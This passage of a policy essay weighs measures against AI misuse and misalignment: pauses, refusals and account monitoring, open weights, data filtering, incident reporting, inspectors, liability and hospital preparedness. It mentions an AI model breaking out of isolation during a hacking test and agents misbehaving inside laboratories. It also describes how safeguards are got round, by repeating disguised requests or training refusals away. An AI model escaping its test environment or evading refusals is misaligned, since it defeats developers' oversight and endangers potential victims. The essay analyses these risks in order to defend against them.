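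Perplexity would be a poor legal threshold on its own. Developers test on different data, so their numbers aren't comparable, and nobody outside OpenAI can check figures based on its private code. Training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable without changing the measured perplexity. According to Webtekno, Altman and Brockman don't say who should enforce the limits.

Any such limit works less well if only the leading companies accept it. If closed developers stop for six weeks and open-weight developers carry on, their four-month lead in general ability shrinks to about two and a half months. Criminals who rely on open-weight models get a new ability at about the same time as before, while defenders with early access to the closed model have less time to prepare. Open-weight developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from the leaders. Still,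 a pause by one company does more to prevent accidents in its own laboratory than to stop criminals.

Some critics want much more than a slower pace. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field while setting a good example also makes its rivals race harder. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He rejects a ban because he thinks authoritarian states would build the technology first. This argument has some force, but his own plan also eventually depends on an agreement with those states.

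### Safeguards on closed models

Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects major AI-enabled incidents to come mostly from open-weight models and from closed models with poor safeguards. He thinks a closed model can be very secure if its developer uses every layer of protection, from filtered training data to account monitoring, but this takes a lot of work. He says that training a model as well as possible to refuse cleverly disguised requests usually takes more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips.

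Account monitoring matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to trick a model has a 1% chance of success. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 95%. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance is about 5%. The attacker can open another account, so account monitoring works better with identity checks.

All of these layers have drawbacks. Casper points out that a developer can't maximise usefulness and minimise risk at the same time, because legitimate and harmful virology overlap. The safeguards can also hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face was investigating the July attack.

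Restricted release avoids part of this problem by giving the full model to a few trusted users first, as Anthropic did with defenders in Project Glasswing. It works only while nobody else publishes an equally capable model. It also lets the developer decide who gets protected first, and a large bank is more likely to be chosen than a small-town water utility.

### The dispute over open weights

Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. There are no accounts to close, and users can switch off any filter that runs beside the model. The model's trained refusals remain, but Casper says people can train them away for a few thousand dollars at most. He found roughly 15,000 altered models on Hugging Face, which suggests that this is common, but we can't tell from that count how many people use such models for crime, since many are probably weak or hardly ever downloaded.

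Filtering the training data is more promising, because someone who alters the model has to teach it the missing knowledge rather than just remove a refusal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch without text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted later attempts to add the knowledge far better than models with other safeguards, and did about as well on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, so filtering protects less against someone who can find the right papers.

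Filtering also seems unlikely to work for hacking. Dangerous virology is a small part of the knowledge a general-purpose model needs, and programmers have no use for it. But knowledge about software flaws is much the same as knowledge about writing good software, so a developer that removed it all would have a model that few programmers wanted.

The case for publishing weights anyway is strong. Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking its maker, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and nobody can take it away. Hugging Face finished its investigation with an open-weight model. Someone running one would not have been affected by the government order that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June.

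Another worry is that a few companies could end up with too much power. Altman himself warned the UN Security Council about this, according to Rai. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let them shut out everyone else, and that Amodei never explains who would watch the regulators.

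In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the danger that open models add to what people can already do with other tools. They found too little evidence to estimate this risk for most kinds of misuse. Marginal risk is the right measure, but it can change as models improve. An open model that could barely write a working program added almost nothing to the risk of hacking, but GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits by itself, so the risk it adds is harder to dismiss.

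These arguments still hold if developers delay releasing some new abilities. A hospital that wants to keep its records private loses little if the strongest hacking model becomes available six months later. Such a delay, together with filtered biology data, would preserve most of the benefits of openness. But the most important open-weight developers are Chinese, so American rules alone can't bring this about.

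### Incident reports and outside inspectors

Accident reports help other companies avoid the same mistake. If other developers had known in the spring about Anthropic's first break-in during a hacking test, they would have had a reason to check whether their own tests were properly isolated. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice the July attack.

Companies may also keep quiet about incidents if they expect a lawsuit. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone. Altman has called for faster reporting of AI incidents and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Victims would still need to hear about an incident directly, because a confidential report doesn't help someone whose passwords an AI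 agent has stolen.

Outside inspectors can look for problems that a company has missed or prefers to ignore. Amodei compares the evaluators at Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 and, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded, did not do enough to make the bank fix them. METR's six researchers have even less power, since Anthropic invited them and could presumably end the arrangement. Inspectors could have objected when OpenAI let its tests continue in June, but objecting would have helped only if someone had been obliged to listen.

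Other proposals would make inspection depend less on the company's goodwill. Demis Hassabis wants an international body to certify powerful models according to their abilities, and Elon Musk suggests that developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased product.

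### Liability and insurance

Making developers liable for harm that reasonable care would have prevented gives them a reason to find the best precautions themselves, so a regulator doesn't have to know them in advance. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside new regulation, so that a company can't escape a lawsuit merely by complying with an AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but doesn't think liability is enough, because the incentives are misaligned.

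One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion faces a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage through carelessness. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion a year on a precaution that removed the danger, although society would gain a net $9 billion a year on average. Liability works better for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, which a large company can easily pay for.

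Compulsory insurance for AI developers could help, since insurers would want to inspect them and charge more for reckless behaviour. But insurers have almost no past AI disasters on which to base prices, and one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. They face a similar problem with terrorism, so the US Treasury asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, such as a bomb that contaminates part of Atlanta. Such exercises at least show which losses nobody has insured.

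### Preparing the likely victims

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy its effects. A hospital can avoid some attacks by taking old equipment off the internet. It can defend itself by dividing its network, so that an intruder in the billing system can't reach the intensive care unit's systems. It can remedy the effects by keeping backups offline and having staff practise treating patients using paper records.

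The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which involved no AI, shows how much ordinary preparation can reduce harm. A self-spreading program locked computers in English hospitals and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Installing the patch, or putting a suitable firewall in front of the machines, would have prevented most of the disruption.

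In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of organisations in an open letter that asked organisations to replace outdated technology, improve logins and invest in security staff. Rai reports that they thought there might be only months left to strengthen defences. This is good advice, but a hospital that still uses old scanners probably can't afford to replace them. The people who profit from AI are mostly not the ones who have to pay for protection against it, which is a fair argument for making developers contribute.

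Laboratories and their suppliers can prepare too. Some companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that the screening software missed many of the new versions. They worked with its makers to improve the software before publishing the result. The improved software caught most of the versions likely to work, but not all. Screening also won't stop a customer who can order from a company that doesn't do it.

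There is a limit to what preparation can achieve. Rai also reports on a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which asked 272 experts about AI risks. The experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause a catastrophe within five years at 12%, even with practical countermeasures. The study defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 12% figure is expert opinion, not a measurement, and a cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. But few of these experts seem to expect countermeasures to remove the danger.

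Governments can also prepare for the political aftermath of an attack. Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could lead to hasty rules, including compulsory data collection and surveillance. Casper and his co-authors at the Belfer Center wrote their October paper partly for this reason. In this "pre-mortem", they imagined that such an attack had already happened and worked out what would have made it possible. They argue that AI companies need to act decisively now. If an attack happens anyway, they hope their work will better inform the debate about how to prevent the next one.

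### Misuse, misalignment or both

AI as Normal Technology points out that neither alignment nor outside control of agents stops malicious users. A perfectly obedient agent can still work for a thief. Account monitoring can address such users, but not an agent that misbehaves in its developer's laboratory.

| Measure | Against malicious use | Against misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the frontier | Little, unless open-weight developers slow down too | Yes, if researchers use the time well |
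| Refusals and account monitoring | Yes, for closed models | Hardly |
| Filtering biology data | Yes, including for open-weight models | Hardly |
| Delaying or restricting release | Yes, until others publish a similar model | Not during internal use |
| Isolating and monitoring agents | Hardly | Yes |
| Incident reports and outside inspectors | Partly | Yes, if someone has to act on the findings |
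| Liability and insurance | Partly | Yes, for damage the developer can pay for |
| Patches, divided networks and backups | Yes | Yes |

The measures in the last row work against both misuse and misaligned systems because they don't depend on who is attacking. A hospital with good backups can recover its records whether a gang or a runaway AI agent deleted them. It can make those backups without an agreement with China or an AI company, although it does need the money. These measures work best against hacking. Against a new virus, the equivalents would be early detection, protective equipment and vaccines, which take much longer to prepare than backups.
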